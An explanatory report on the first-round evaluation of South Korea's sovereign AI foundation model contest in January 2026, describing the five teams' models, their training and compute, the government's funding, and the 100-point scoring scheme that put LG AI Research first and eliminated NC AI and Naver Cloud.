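# The first-round evaluation of South Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project, January 2026

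## The Korean project and its first-round contest

The Independent AI Foundation Model project is a South Korean government programme that aims to produce a large AI model designed and trained by Korean organisations and performing at least 95% as well as the leading models abroad. The Ministry of Science and ICT opened it in June 2025 as an elimination contest. The ministry offered five teams support in chips, data and money, and planned to evaluate their models every six months, dropping one team each time until two were left. The first evaluation ended on 15 January 2026 with LG AI Research in first place. The ministry eliminated two teams instead of one. NC AI's score was too low, and the ministry did not accept Naver Cloud's model as independently trained.

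The contest up to that day ran as follows.

- 20 June 2025: the ministry launches the project and calls for applications.
- 21 July 2025: applications close, with 15 consortia in the running.
- 4 August 2025: the ministry names the five "elite teams".
- 9 September 2025: the teams attend a launch ceremony and receive a "K-AI" emblem.
- 20 November 2025: the ministry tells the teams that the first evaluation will run from 1 to 15 January, not in December.
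- 30 December 2025: the teams present their models to the public in Seoul.
- 11 January 2026: LG AI Research announces its benchmark results.
- 15 January 2026: the ministry announces the results of the first round.

### What the teams had to build

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks, such as answering questions and writing software. It consists mostly of numbers called weights, or parameters, which determine its output for a given input. The largest entry in this contest had around 500 billion parameters.

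A team that trains a language model from scratch first chooses an architecture, which determines how the model's numerical weights combine with one another and with the input. It then sets the weights to random values, so the model initially produces gibberish. During pre-training, the model predicts the next fragment of a text, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Repeating this over an enormous body of text produces a working model and occupies hundreds or thousands of expensive chips for weeks.

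Fine-tuning is much cheaper. The developer starts with weights that someone else has trained and continues the training on a smaller set of data, such as Korean legal documents. Open-weight models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, make this easy because anyone can download their weights and use them under their licences. A Korean company could fine-tune one of these models on Korean text and quite possibly do well in tests without ever having trained a large model from scratch.

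The ministry wanted to rule this out. According to Digital Today, its notice defined an independent model as one whose makers carried out every stage in Korea, from design through pre-training, and excluded models made by fine-tuning foreign ones. Teams could still use open-source components. Deciding how much of a finished model may come from elsewhere is harder than the definition suggests, and Naver Cloud's place in the contest came to depend on that decision.

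The performance target was 95% of a leading foreign model's performance on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a marking rule, used to compare models. If the foreign model solves 80 problems out of 100, a Korean model has to solve 76 to meet the target. According to Asia Business Daily's *Korean-Style ChatGPT in the Works*, the ministry's standard was the performance of global models released within the previous six months, so the target would rise as the teams worked. By January 2026, models from June 2025 would be too old to serve as the comparison.

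The meaning of the 95% target depends on which foreign model and benchmarks are chosen. It is easy to meet on a test where every good model scores above 90, but may be very hard to meet on one that separates the best models from the rest. When the ministry chose the teams in August 2025, it had not settled the evaluation method, which it later worked out in discussions with them. There were practical reasons for this, since the teams were building different kinds of model, but it also gave them a say in how they would be evaluated.

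### Why the government wanted its own model

The idea predates the June launch by some months. In *AI컴퓨팅 인프라 확충을 통한 국가AI역량 강화방안* (2025), a February plan to strengthen the country's AI capacity, the government said that Korean companies' models were more than a year behind American ones and also trailed European ones. It added that the country had far too few chips to develop high-performance models and struggled to attract the best researchers. However, the Chinese company DeepSeek had just shaken the industry with a strong model, and the government thought Korea could use this new phase of competition to move up.

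Politics gave the project a push. Daum News' *S. Korea kicks off national AI team competition for sovereign LLM* described it as the first step towards President Lee Jae-myung's top campaign pledge, and the government's stated ambition is to make South Korea one of the world's three leading AI powers. ("LLM" stands for large language model, a foundation model that works with text. "Sovereign AI" is the usual name for AI that a country can develop and run without depending on foreigners.)

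The security argument is more specific. The ministry wanted Korea to be able to improve its models at any time and control their operation in any situation. Otherwise, it said, the country risked leaks of state secrets and threats to national security. This is a good argument against relying on a service that runs on a foreign company's computers, but a weaker one against open-weight models, since a Korean agency can download the weights and run them on its own machines, where no foreign company can switch them off. But downloading one model doesn't guarantee the agency access to the next one, or the terms of its licence.

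Another reason officials insisted on training from scratch was to build know-how. At the briefing on 15 January, the ministry said that teams should do the training themselves instead of "free-riding on someone else's training experience", according to the transcript published as Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026). On this view, the people who have learned to train a large model are worth as much to the country as the model. This helps explain the independence rule, because a fine-tuned foreign model might serve users just as well but would not give Korean engineers the experience that the state was paying for.

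The project was also industrial policy. The ministry said at the same briefing that it cared less about the ranking than about using fierce competition to raise Korean AI companies to a global level. It also wanted the results to spread, so when it selected the five teams, it counted in their favour that all of them proposed to release their models on terms that let other companies use them commercially.

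### Chips, data and money

The first funding came from a supplementary budget. The South Korean government's *‘국가 AI역량 강화방안’ 후속조치* (2025), the April follow-up to the February plan, still used the project's working title, "World Best LLM", and budgeted 193.6 billion won for it. Of this, 157.6 billion was for renting GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips used to train AI models), 30 billion for data, 5 billion for attracting researchers from abroad and 1 billion for running costs. The plan was to support up to five teams for up to three years.

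Press reports usually round the sum to about 200 billion won, or $136 million, as in The Korea Times' *Gov’t to conduct 1st evaluation of national AI foundation model project* (2025). TechCrunch's *How South Korea plans to best OpenAI Google others with homegrown AI* gives a much larger figure of 530 billion won, or about $390 million. The two figures probably cover different things. The 157.6 billion won paid for rented GPUs only until the middle of 2026. After that, the ministry meant to supply the teams from a stock of 10,000 GPUs that the state would buy under a separate budget of 1.46 trillion won, and a total that includes a share of those chips would be higher. The itemised official figure is safer to use for the first round.

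By design, only LG AI Research, NC AI and Upstage received GPU support. According to Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies*, each got either 512 of Nvidia's B200 chips or 1,024 of the older H100. In January 2026 Digital Today listed 512 B200s for LG AI Research but only 512 H100s for Upstage, half of what the August terms would suggest. The reason for the difference is unclear. Asia Business Daily's *Only the Top 2 Will Survive* reported that renting 1,000 GPUs for one team for half a year cost the state 31 billion won.

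SK Telecom and Naver Cloud received no GPUs from the state in this round because both had won a separate tender to rent GPUs to the project. Two of the five contestants therefore provided the machines on which their three rivals trained, an awkward arrangement for a contest. Some of the companies reportedly could not get the rented GPUs to run at full performance, which slowed their work. The ministry called such trouble normal in the early stages of building large models and moved the evaluation from December to January to make up for the delay. It is hard to tell from outside whether the extra weeks were enough for the teams that had lost time.

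All five teams asked for data. The ministry set aside 10 billion won for jointly purchased datasets, including material from the National Archives, Statistics Korea and the Korean Intellectual Property Office, and another 20 billion won for broadcast video. Each team also got 2.8 billion won to build and process its own datasets, slightly less than the 3 to 5 billion a year that the ministry had advertised in June. This data support totaled 44 billion won, well above the 30 billion in the April plan. Support for hiring researchers from abroad, worth up to 2 billion won a year, went only to Upstage, the only team to request it.

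### Five teams out of fifteen

Applicants could form consortia and had to include university students. The ministry cut the 15 applications to ten after a document review, then to five after presentations, according to Inven Global's *Naver Cloud, UpStage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research*. It judged applicants on their technical ability and experience, objectives, development strategy, and the contribution they expected to make to the wider economy. Prominent applicants eliminated at the last stage included the telecoms company KT, the start-up Motif Technologies, the science university KAIST, and Kakao, which runs the country's dominant messaging app.

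The partners and aims below come mainly from the Korea Times report *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025). The names of the team heads come from Asia Business Daily's *Five National AI Teams Receive 'K-AI' Emblem at Project Launch Ceremony*.

| Lead organisation | Head | Partners include | Stated aim in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naver Cloud, part of the internet company Naver | Kim Yuwon | Naver, the US-based start-up Twelve Labs, universities | A single "omni" model for text, images and sound, open to the general public |
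| Upstage, a start-up | Kim Sunghoon | The start-ups Nota, Lablup and Flitto | A model on a par with the global leaders |
| SK Telecom, a telecoms operator | Yoo Youngsang | Krafton (games), 42dot (mobility), Rebellions (AI chips) | AI agents for the public and for particular industries |
| NC AI, from the games industry | Lee Yeonsoo | Lotte Innovate, universities | A family of models with 200 billion parameters, for use in industry |
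| LG AI Research, the LG group's AI institute | Lim Woohyung | LG Uplus, LG CNS, FuriosaAI (AI chips) | An open model that exceeds 100% of the performance of the world's best |

NC AI's consortium also included the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), the only government-funded research institute in the contest. LG's aim was higher than the government's own.

### The planned rounds

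The original schedule would cut the field from five teams to four in the first half of 2026, three in the second half, and two in 2027. The ministry had promised to raise a surviving team's allotment from about 500 GPUs to more than 1,000, depending on the evaluations. An eliminated company without a large cluster of its own would therefore lose the means to train its next model as well as its place in the project.

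The first round was meant to remove one team, but it left three teams instead of four. On 15 January, the ministry said that it would recruit a replacement and that it now intended to narrow the field to two by the end of 2026, with support continuing through 2027. Nam (2026) reported in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* that by September 2026 the ministry was reviewing the direction of the whole project.

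The teams had less than five months to prepare between their selection on 4 August and 30 December, when they presented their models to more than 1,000 people from industry and research at the Coex convention centre in southern Seoul. The Korea Times' *Consortia unveil models for national AI project* (2025) described booths where the public could try the models. The evaluation began two days after the presentation. LG AI Research announced its own benchmark results on 11 January, four days before the ministry published its verdict.

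## The five models that were submitted

Four of the five teams built mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small part of their weights for each piece of text. The fifth, Naver Cloud, built models that use all of their weights every time but also accept images and, in one case, sound.

In the table below, total parameters are all the weights in a model, and active parameters are those used to process any one token (a word or a piece of a word). Context length is the number of tokens a model can take in at once. "K" stands for 1,024 here, so 256K is 262,144 tokens. Most of the figures come from the teams' technical reports: LG AI Research's *K-EXAONE Technical Report* (2026), SK Telecom's *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), the Upstage Solar Team's *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), and Naver Cloud's *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) and *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026). Those for VAETKI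 come from the model card that NC AI published with the weights.

| Team and model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Context length | Inputs | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LG AI Research, K-EXAONE | 236 billion | 23 billion | 11 trillion | 256K | Text | LG's own |
| SK Telecom, A.X K1 | 519 billion | 33 billion | About 10 trillion | 128K | Text | Apache 2.0 |
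| Upstage, Solar Open | 102.6 billion | 12 billion | 19.7 trillion | 128K | Text | Upstage's own |
| Naver Cloud, HyperCLOVA X 32B Think | 32 billion | 32 billion | | 128K | Text, images, video | Naver's own |
| Naver Cloud, HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni | 8 billion | 8 billion | | | Text, images, sound | Naver's own |
| NC AI, VAETKI | 112.2 billion | 10.1 billion | 9.8 trillion | 32K | Text | MIT |

Naver Cloud has two rows because it released two models, and it is unclear which one the ministry scored. The Korea Times reported that the company showed Omni at the public presentation in December. The larger model, Think, went through four stages of pre-training. The first used 6 trillion tokens, so the total must be higher. Think's context length comes from its model card, *HyperCLOVAX SEED Think 32B*. Omni was first trained on text alone, then on at least 2.6 trillion tokens of mixed text, images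 and sound.

### How K-EXAONE's experts work

K-EXAONE, the eventual winner, has 48 layers, and every token passes through all of them. In each layer, the attention part lets the model draw on earlier tokens, for instance to connect a pronoun with the name it refers to. The feed-forward part then processes each token separately, and in a large model it contains most of the weights. LG's earlier EXAONE models were "dense", meaning every token went through every weight.

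In K-EXAONE, LG replaced the single feed-forward network with 128 smaller ones, called experts. (It kept the first layer dense to make training more stable.) In each of the other layers, a token goes through these steps:

1. A small network called the router gives each of the 128 experts a score for this token.
2. The eight experts with the highest scores process the token.
3. One additional expert, which all tokens share, processes it too.
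4. The layer combines the nine results and passes them on.

The router makes a new choice of experts for every token in every layer. The model uses only about 23 billion of its 236 billion weights, or 10%, for any one token. LG did not assign the experts subjects, such as law or medicine. The router and the experts are trained together, and the resulting division of labour is often hard to describe.

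If the router sends most tokens to a few experts during training, the other experts learn very little. LG discouraged this with a small penalty for uneven use. It also had each expert process every token the router sent it, whereas some designs discard the excess tokens when an expert reaches its capacity.

The design saves computation but not memory. Any of the experts may be needed for the next token, so all 236 billion weights have to stay in the chips' memory. At one byte per weight, they take up 236 gigabytes. LG advertised that K-EXAONE runs on Nvidia A100-class hardware, according to Digital Today, but an A100 holds at most 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone would need three of them. Upstage's much smaller model also needs several chips. Its model card, *Solar Open 100B*, lists four A100s as the minimum.

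LG also trained an extra module to predict the token after next. When the model is in use, this module drafts a token ahead, and the main model checks it. By LG's measurement, this makes the output about 1.5 times as fast.

### How much computation the training took

There is a common rule of thumb for the computation needed to train a language model: six operations per active parameter per token. Two of the six, a multiplication and an addition, go into making the prediction. The other four go into working out how to adjust the weights afterwards. For K-EXAONE this gives

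6 × 23 billion × 11 trillion ≈ 1.52 × 10^24 operations.

LG reports exactly this figure, so it probably used the same rule instead of measuring the computation its chips performed. A dense model with 236 billion parameters would have needed about ten times as much computation for the same text. This saving is the main attraction of the mixture-of-experts design for a team with a fixed number of chips.

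The same rule gives roughly 2.0 × 10^24 operations for A.X K1, 1.4 × 10^24 for Solar Open, 0.6 × 10^24 for VAETKI, and 1.2 × 10^24 for the first pre-training stage of Naver Cloud's 32-billion-parameter model. The leading entries were therefore much closer in computation than in size. A.X K1 has five times as many weights as Solar Open but took only about 1.4 times the computation.

NC AI trained VAETKI with less than half as much computation as LG, SK Telecom or Upstage used, which is probably part of the reason its score was too low to advance. It isn't clear why NC AI used so little, since it trained on 1,016 H100 chips, almost exactly the number the ministry had offered.

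### Attention and the memory for long texts

K-EXAONE's other main saving is in attention, the step in which a model compares each token with earlier ones. To avoid repeating work, the model keeps a key-value cache, which holds a set of numbers for every earlier token in every layer. With global attention, each layer uses all the earlier text, so the cache keeps growing as the text gets longer. A layer with sliding-window attention uses only the tokens within a fixed distance, so the computer can delete older entries.

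LG's K-EXAONE has 48 layers, of which 36 use a sliding window of 128 tokens, roughly a paragraph, and 12 use global attention. Information from outside the window can still reach the end of a long document through those 12 layers.

At the full context length of 262,144 tokens, the saving works out as follows.

- Global attention in every layer: 48 × 262,144 ≈ 12.58 million cache entries.
- K-EXAONE: 12 × 262,144 + 36 × 128 ≈ 3.15 million cache entries.

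K-EXAONE therefore needs about a quarter of the memory. Each cache entry has 2,048 numbers (eight key-value heads, each with 128 numbers for the key and 128 for the value). At two bytes per number, the cache for a single long document shrinks from about 52 gigabytes to 13. This matters to anyone who runs the model as a service, because each user working on a long document needs a separate cache.

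Almost all of this saving comes from having only 12 global layers. Even with the 4,096-token window of EXAONE 4.0, LG's previous model, K-EXAONE's cache at full length would be only about 26% of the all-global size. The shorter window makes more difference to short texts. For a text of 4,096 tokens, it cuts the cache to 27% of the all-global size, while the old window would save nothing.

LG claims a 70% cut relative to EXAONE 4.0, which already mixed global and sliding-window layers and, according to LG AI Research's *EXAONE 4.0 32B*, had 64 layers in total. The calculation above compares K-EXAONE with a hypothetical version of itself, so the two percentages don't confirm each other, even though they are similar.

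SK Telecom also considered sliding windows, which looked promising in small experiments but behaved unreliably when the team spread long texts across many chips. The team dropped them to keep training stable. A.X K1 instead uses multi-head latent attention, which stores a compressed version of each cache entry. NC AI combined compression with a mix of local and global layers. In The Asia Business Daily's *NC AI Unveils Industry-Specific Multimodal Foundation Model 'Vaetki'*, the company claimed an 83% cut in cache memory "compared to conventional methods". That figure is hard to compare with LG's without knowing which methods NC AI meant.

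### How LG trained K-EXAONE

Pre-training moved in three stages from general knowledge to specialist knowledge and then to reasoning. LG added synthetic step-by-step reasoning to some of the documents, so that the training data included possible steps to a conclusion as well as the conclusion. It also added German, Japanese and Vietnamese to the Korean, English and Spanish of EXAONE 4.0, and generated synthetic text because some languages had less data than others.

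LG enlarged the new model's vocabulary from about 100,000 tokens to 150,000 and made about a fifth of them "superwords", which cover common sequences of words. "New York", for example, can be one token instead of two. On average, each token now covers about 30% more text. The token counts in the table are only roughly comparable because each team has its own vocabulary, so the same number of tokens may represent different amounts of text.

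Most of the pre-training used passages of up to 8K tokens. LG then extended the limit to 32K and finally to 256K, mixing in short texts so that the model would not get worse at handling them. LG tested whether the model could retrieve a piece of information hidden in a long text, and repeated the training until the model did this almost perfectly at every length.

A pre-trained model can continue a text but is not yet much use as an assistant, so LG post-trained its model in three stages.

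In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned from a large collection of instructions paired with good responses. Some examples involved using software tools. Real tools are expensive to connect, so LG had language models build simulated ones, along with a test of whether each task had succeeded. LG then removed tasks that were unrealistic or impossible.

**Reinforcement learning.** The model attempted problems in mathematics, programming, science and instruction-following, and a program or another language model marked the answers. Suppose it gives four answers to a problem and only one is right. The right answer gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0. The algorithm subtracts the average of the other three rewards from each reward, which leaves the right answer with +1 and each wrong answer with −1/3. After rescaling these values, it adjusts the weights to make answers with positive values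 more likely and those with negative values less likely.

If all four answers are wrong, all four values are zero and there is nothing to learn from comparing them. According to the technical report, LG dropped such problems. However, in *Korea's Flagship AI, Completed with Proprietary Technology*, an article for general readers, LG AI Research describes keeping them and giving the wrong answers a small negative reward. The technical report is probably the better guide to what LG did for this model.

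LG used preference learning for requests without a single right answer, such as creative writing and ordinary conversation. The model produced several responses to each request, and LG scored them with fixed rules, such as a safety check, and with rubrics for creativity, logic and naturalness. LG then trained the model to produce responses more like the higher-scoring ones.

LG used data from the ministry and its agencies, including the National Information Society Agency (NIA), for the Korean material in post-training. NC AI also built datasets with the NIA's support, totaling 7.6 billion tokens for pre-training and 10 billion for post-training. The NIA also ran one of the first-round tests. This doesn't mean that any test questions reached the teams, but it is a reason to ask how the agency kept its testing separate from its work on training data.

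### SK Telecom's larger model

A.X K1 has more than twice as many weights as K-EXAONE, but only about 1.4 times as many active ones. It has 61 layers and 192 experts. Like K-EXAONE, it uses eight of those experts plus a shared one for each token.

SK Telecom expected to have 1,024 Nvidia H200 chips for about 75 days. It estimated how many operations they could perform in that time and chose the model's size and the amount of training text accordingly. The chips ran more slowly than it had assumed, mainly because of the network between them. After several days the company increased the number of chips to 1,536, and pre-training took about 73 days in total. LG, Upstage and NC AI depended on chips allotted by the state and may not have been able to add more.

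Because of its size, A.X K1 was trained on relatively little text per weight, about 19 tokens, compared with 47 for K-EXAONE and 192 for Solar Open. SK Telecom acknowledges that it prioritized the capacity to store knowledge over the most efficient use of its training budget, and argues that the model would improve with more resources. That seems likely, but the first-round evaluators could only assess the model as it was in January.

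The company lists a context length of 128K tokens for the model, but the pre-training stages it describes stop at 32K. LG, by contrast, trained K-EXAONE on texts up to the full length it advertises.

SK Telecom's plans for A.X K1 help explain the preference for size. SK Telecom (2025) described it as a "teacher model" for smaller, more specialised ones. A teacher model generates examples from which smaller models learn, so a company can justify making it large even if few customers could afford to run it. Users can also choose between long reasoning and quick answers. To offer both modes, the team fine-tuned a separate version of the model for each and averaged their weights, giving 80% to the reasoning version. The merged model tended to confuse the two modes, so the team then trained it on questions that came with both kinds of answer.

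### The smaller entries

Upstage focused on data. Korean makes up only 0.8% of indexed web content, so the team generated 4.5 trillion tokens of synthetic text to supplement what it could collect. Upstage presents Solar Open as a method for any language with less data than English or Chinese. The model's large vocabulary of 196,608 tokens serves the same purpose. In a test on ordinary Korean responses, each Solar Open token covered 36% more text than a token of OpenAI's gpt-oss, so Korean takes less computation to process.

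Upstage says in the Solar report that it trained on 480 B200s, which fits the ministry's offer of 512. Digital Today's figure of 512 H100s was therefore probably wrong.

VAETKI is close to Solar Open in size, but NC AI trained it on half as many tokens and gave it a quarter of the context length. In 2025, NC AI had announced a family of models with 200 billion parameters, while its research partner ETRI wrote of a model on the 100-billion scale. The consortium delivered a model of the size ETRI described. VAETKI was meant for companies in fields such as manufacturing and defence that want to run AI on their own machines, and NC AI also offered them versions with 20 billion and 7 billion parameters.

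NC AI is unusually open about its data. Three public collections of web text and code supplied 8.1 trillion of the 9.8 trillion tokens used to train VAETKI. The two collections labelled as Korean total 123 billion tokens, just over 1% of the data. This is a small share for a national model and shows the shortage of Korean text that Upstage tried to fill with synthetic text. The model card also records that NC AI trained VAETKI on Naver Cloud's platform.

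Naver Cloud aimed instead to build an assistant that could work with text, images and sound. In its 32-billion-parameter model, an encoder converts pictures and video into a form that the language model can process alongside words. The origin of that encoder became a central issue in the company's elimination. A picture takes up at most about 3,000 tokens and a video about 11,000. This model produces only text, while the 8-billion-parameter Omni can also produce pictures and speech. Naver describes Omni as a first step towards a general assistant, which is fair given its size.

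The 32-billion-parameter model is dense, meaning that it uses all of its weights for every token. It therefore does more computation per token than K-EXAONE, which has seven times as many weights in total.

### What LG said about its data

When LG AI Research announced its benchmark results on 11 January, it suggested that K-EXAONE had room to improve. Lee Jin-sik, who leads its EXAONE Lab, told The Korea Times (2026) that limited time and infrastructure had led the team to plan for "using only about half of our available training data".

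If 11 trillion tokens was about half, LG had about 22 trillion. Training K-EXAONE on all of them would have doubled the computation to about 3 × 10^24 operations and taken roughly twice as long on the same chips. This constraint was partly a result of the model size LG chose. With the computation it used, LG could have trained a model with about 11.5 billion active parameters on all 22 trillion tokens, which is very nearly what Upstage did with Solar Open.

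Training on the unused half would probably have made K-EXAONE better, though perhaps not by much, because developers tend to use their best data first and extra text usually helps less as the total grows.

### What others may do with the models

All five teams published weights, but on different terms. NC AI used the MIT licence, and SK Telecom's *SKT Consortium Advances to Phase 2 of Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project* lists Apache 2.0 as the licence for A.X K1. Both are standard open-source licences that let anyone use, modify and sell the model as long as they keep the required notices.

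LG's licence is narrower. A company may use and modify K-EXAONE for commercial purposes, such as running it in its own offices, but it needs a separate agreement with LG to distribute the model, or anything derived from it, commercially. The name of any derived model must also begin with "K-EXAONE". These terms allow commercial use, as the ministry had wanted, but leave LG in control of much of the market for products built on its model.

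Naver Cloud permits commercial use under the conditions of its own licence, NAVER's *HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think Model License Agreement* (2025). Upstage releases Solar Open's code under Apache 2.0 and the weights under its own licence, which an earlier version of the model card, Upstage's *Solar Open Model*, called the "Solar-Apache License 2.0". FuriosaAI, LG's chip-making partner in a rival consortium, has released *Solar-Open-100B-NVFP4A16*, a compressed version of Upstage's model that runs on FuriosaAI's chips.

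## How the 100 points were divided and where the teams placed

The ministry scored the five teams out of 100, with 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for a review by outside experts and 25 for trials by users. LG AI Research came first with 90.2 points, compared with a five-team average of 79.7. The ministry did not publish totals for the other four teams.

### The marking scheme

The benchmark points came from three sets of tests, so the full scheme, as Digital Today reported it, had five parts.

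| Part | Points | What it consisted of |
|---|---|---|
| NIA benchmark | 10 | The National Information Society Agency's own tests, including mathematics, long texts and safety |
| Common benchmarks | 20 | 13 internationally known tests, the same for every team |
| Target benchmark | 10 | Five tests comparing each model with the foreign model its team had set as a target |
| Expert review | 35 | Ten outside specialists reading the teams' technical reports and training logs |
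| User trials | 25 | 49 AI professionals trying out websites that ran on the models |

The common benchmarks, worth 20 of the 100 points, are the easiest part for an outsider to check because the tests are well known and all five teams published their model weights. Another 60 points depended on the judgement of 59 people.

The second round, which ended in August 2026, kept the 40/35/25 split, according to Money Today's *Second round of the extended match* (2026). Kim (2026), a journalist at the business daily Edaily, objected that putting 60 points on expert and user ratings favoured usability over technical ability, and asked what the project was for. The question is reasonable, because only benchmarks measure progress towards the project's 95% target. But developers can tune a model to do well on well-known tests, and checking that a team trained its own model requires reading the training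 logs.

The ministry also described the evaluation under two headings. The "AI Frontier Index" covered the model's performance. The "AI Diffusion Index" covered its usefulness and wider effects: whether it would work in real settings, how much it would cost to run given its size, and what the team planned to contribute to the AI industry in Korea and abroad. The ministry published no score under either heading. The benchmarks clearly belong to the first and the user trials to the second, but the experts considered both the technology and the plans for spreading it. Performance was therefore worth between 40 and 75 points, depending on how much of the expert review counts towards it.

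Two public bodies, the National IT Industry Promotion Agency (NIPA) and the Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), announced the results with the ministry. Bizhankook's *'White Apron' Naver Eliminated* instead names the Institute for Information & Communications Technology Planning & Evaluation, probably by mistake. Digital Today's *Govt launches repechage for sovereign AI foundation model project after first review* also names NIPA and the TTA, and NIPA had to answer to parliament in October 2026 about the choice of evaluators. 최 (2026), in *독파모 추가선정 위원 8명 중 5명, 기존 심사에도 참여*, reported from that hearing that three first-round evaluators had also sat on the eight-member panel that later chose the replacement team.

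The target benchmark came out of the ministry's discussions with the teams about the rules. In Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026), Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister who announced the results, said the parties agreed to add individual tests because common ones could not fully assess such different models. Some had worried that the individual tests would favour certain companies. Ryu said the ministry had confirmed that they did not, but too few scores have been published for anyone else to check.

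### LG's 90.2 points

The ministry published LG's score in every part of the evaluation. It also gave the five-team average for the total, the expert review and the user trials, but not for the benchmarks. Most of these figures appear in The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*, which gives the expert average as 28.5. Digital Today gives a more precise 28.56.

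The missing benchmark average follows by subtraction:

79.7 − 28.56 − 20.76 ≈ 30.4.

The four teams other than LG averaged about 77.1 points. This follows from the five-team average of 79.7, which gives a total of 398.5, or 308.3 without LG's 90.2. The same calculation works for each part of the evaluation. Figures marked with an asterisk in the table below were calculated this way and are not official. They could be off by up to about 0.1 because the published averages are rounded.

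| Part | Maximum | LG | Average of all five | Average of the other four | LG's lead over the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 | 33.6 | 30.4* | 29.6* | 4.0* |
| Expert review | 35 | 31.6 | 28.56 | 27.8* | 3.8* |
| User trials | 25 | 25.0 | 20.76 | 19.7* | 5.3* |
| Total | 100 | 90.2 | 79.7 | 77.1* | 13.1* |

The user trials accounted for about 40% of LG's lead, the largest share of the three parts, although they carried the fewest points (25 of 100). As a percentage of the points available, LG's advantage was about 21% in the user trials, 11% in the expert review and 10% in the benchmarks.

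This can happen because a part's weight only limits its effect on the result, and the actual effect depends on how far apart the teams' scores are. If every team had received 23 or 24 points from the users, the user trials would hardly have affected the result. LG got all 25, and the others averaged under 20. LG did this with the second-largest model in the contest, even though the panel was also judging how much the models would cost to run.

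LG lost 9.8 of the 100 points. It lost 5.6 of them in the common benchmarks, where no team beat its score of 14.4 out of 20. It lost another 3.4 in the expert evaluation and 0.8 in the NIA benchmark, and none in the target benchmark or the user trials.

With the same scores, LG would still have won if the points had been divided differently, because it was first or joint first in all five parts. Without the user panel, LG has 65.2 points out of 75 and the other four teams average 57.4, a lead of about 10.4 points when rescaled to 100. Counting only the benchmarks gives a lead of about 10.1 on the same scale. Even if the objection to the 60 points for human judgement is valid, it doesn't change LG's first place in January, though it could change the order of the teams below.

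### The other four teams

Naver Cloud, SK Telecom and Upstage placed second to fourth on points, but the ministry has not disclosed their order. NC AI was fifth. Digital Today lists the top four alphabetically, as LG AI Research, Naver Cloud, SK Telecom and Upstage. The ministry then removed Naver Cloud, despite its top-four score, for using another developer's trained weights in part of its model.

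Each of the five teams was scored on five parts, and the ministry published seven of the 25 scores, including all five of LG's. The other two, SK Telecom's 9.2 out of 10 in the NIA benchmark and Upstage's 10 out of 10 in the target benchmark, are public only because they equalled LG's. The ministry published no scores for Naver Cloud or NC AI.

The averages do not help much, because very different results would produce the same averages. Here are two invented sets of totals for the four teams behind LG, each adding up to 308.3.

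| | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth (NC AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close contest for fourth place | 80 | 79 | 78 | 71.3 |
| NC AI far behind | 86 | 84 | 82 | 56.3 |

In the first case, LG finishes more than ten points ahead of the runner-up, and NC AI misses fourth place by 6.7. In the second, LG wins by only 4.2 points, and NC AI falls nearly 26 short of fourth. The published figures fit both cases. They establish only that the runner-up scored between 77.1 and 90.2 and that NC AI scored below 77.1. LG's 13.1-point lead is over an average, so its margin over the runner-up was smaller, perhaps much smaller.

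NC AI lost its place on points alone, so the size of its gap matters. If it was only one or two points behind, slightly different weights or a few different panellists might have eliminated another team instead, whereas no plausible change to the scheme would have closed a gap of 20 points.

The reports also disagree about which score eliminated NC AI. Digital Today's main report says that the ministry added up the scores and found NC AI outside the top four. Digital Today's *From scratch debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project* says that the company failed to clear a threshold in the benchmark evaluation, which would be a separate requirement. At the briefing a journalist asked whether a cut-off score had existed from the start, but the reply in Inven Global's transcript was about the project's aims and did not answer the question. The main report is more likely to be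 right, because it matches the original plan to drop the weakest of the five teams and because none of the reports gives a figure for a benchmark threshold.

### Why the ministry withheld the scores

Ryu said on 15 January that the ministry would be open about its criteria and process but would not reveal individual companies' scores, because publishing them could harm the companies. The ministry would tell each company its own result and the reasons for it. Asked again about scores for companies other than LG, Ryu said the ministry would disclose neither scores nor rankings. Bizhankook reported that the ministry withheld the scores to avoid unnecessary controversy.

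In August, after the second round, Ryu was more specific about the harm, saying that people might read too much into differences in the scores and that a company could suffer an unintended disadvantage (안, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침*). By then the ministry thought it had revealed too much in January. According to Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models* (2026), it believed that naming the first-round leaders in each part had won them more recognition than their scores deserved and had risked stigmatising the other teams.

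This argument has some merit. The contestants sell AI to businesses, and a low mark from the government could make it harder for them to win customers. The risk is greater for a start-up like Upstage than for a telecoms operator like SK Telecom.

But the ministry had already published the most damaging facts: NC AI came last, and Naver Cloud's model did not count as independent. For NC AI, withholding the other results hid only how far behind it was. It may have hurt Naver Cloud, because a company that had come second on points would surely have wanted its customers to know. It also left SK Telecom and Upstage, which had both passed, with only one public score each to show how well they had done.

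The main argument for disclosure is that the public paid for the contest. The state was spending tens of billions of won on chips for each team, and the scores decided who would keep receiving them. Critics made this point after the second round, when the ministry at first named only the teams that had advanced. Edaily's *독파모 2차 평가, 세부 점수 공개 요구…“평가 과정 투명하게 알려야”* (2026) reported calls for the detailed scores because the ministry had said the differences between teams were narrow, and outsiders needed the figures to understand the outcome. The same reasoning applies to the first round, where nobody outside the process knows whether the differences were narrow.

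Motif Technologies, which joined as the replacement team and was eliminated in the second round, complained that it could see its scores but not the reasons for them, according to 김 (2026), in *독파모, 공개된 것은 ‘점수’…남은 것은 평가의 ‘왜’다*. Answering the same complaint about the first round would require publishing the experts' reasons and the rule for converting users' ratings into points, as well as the 18 missing scores.

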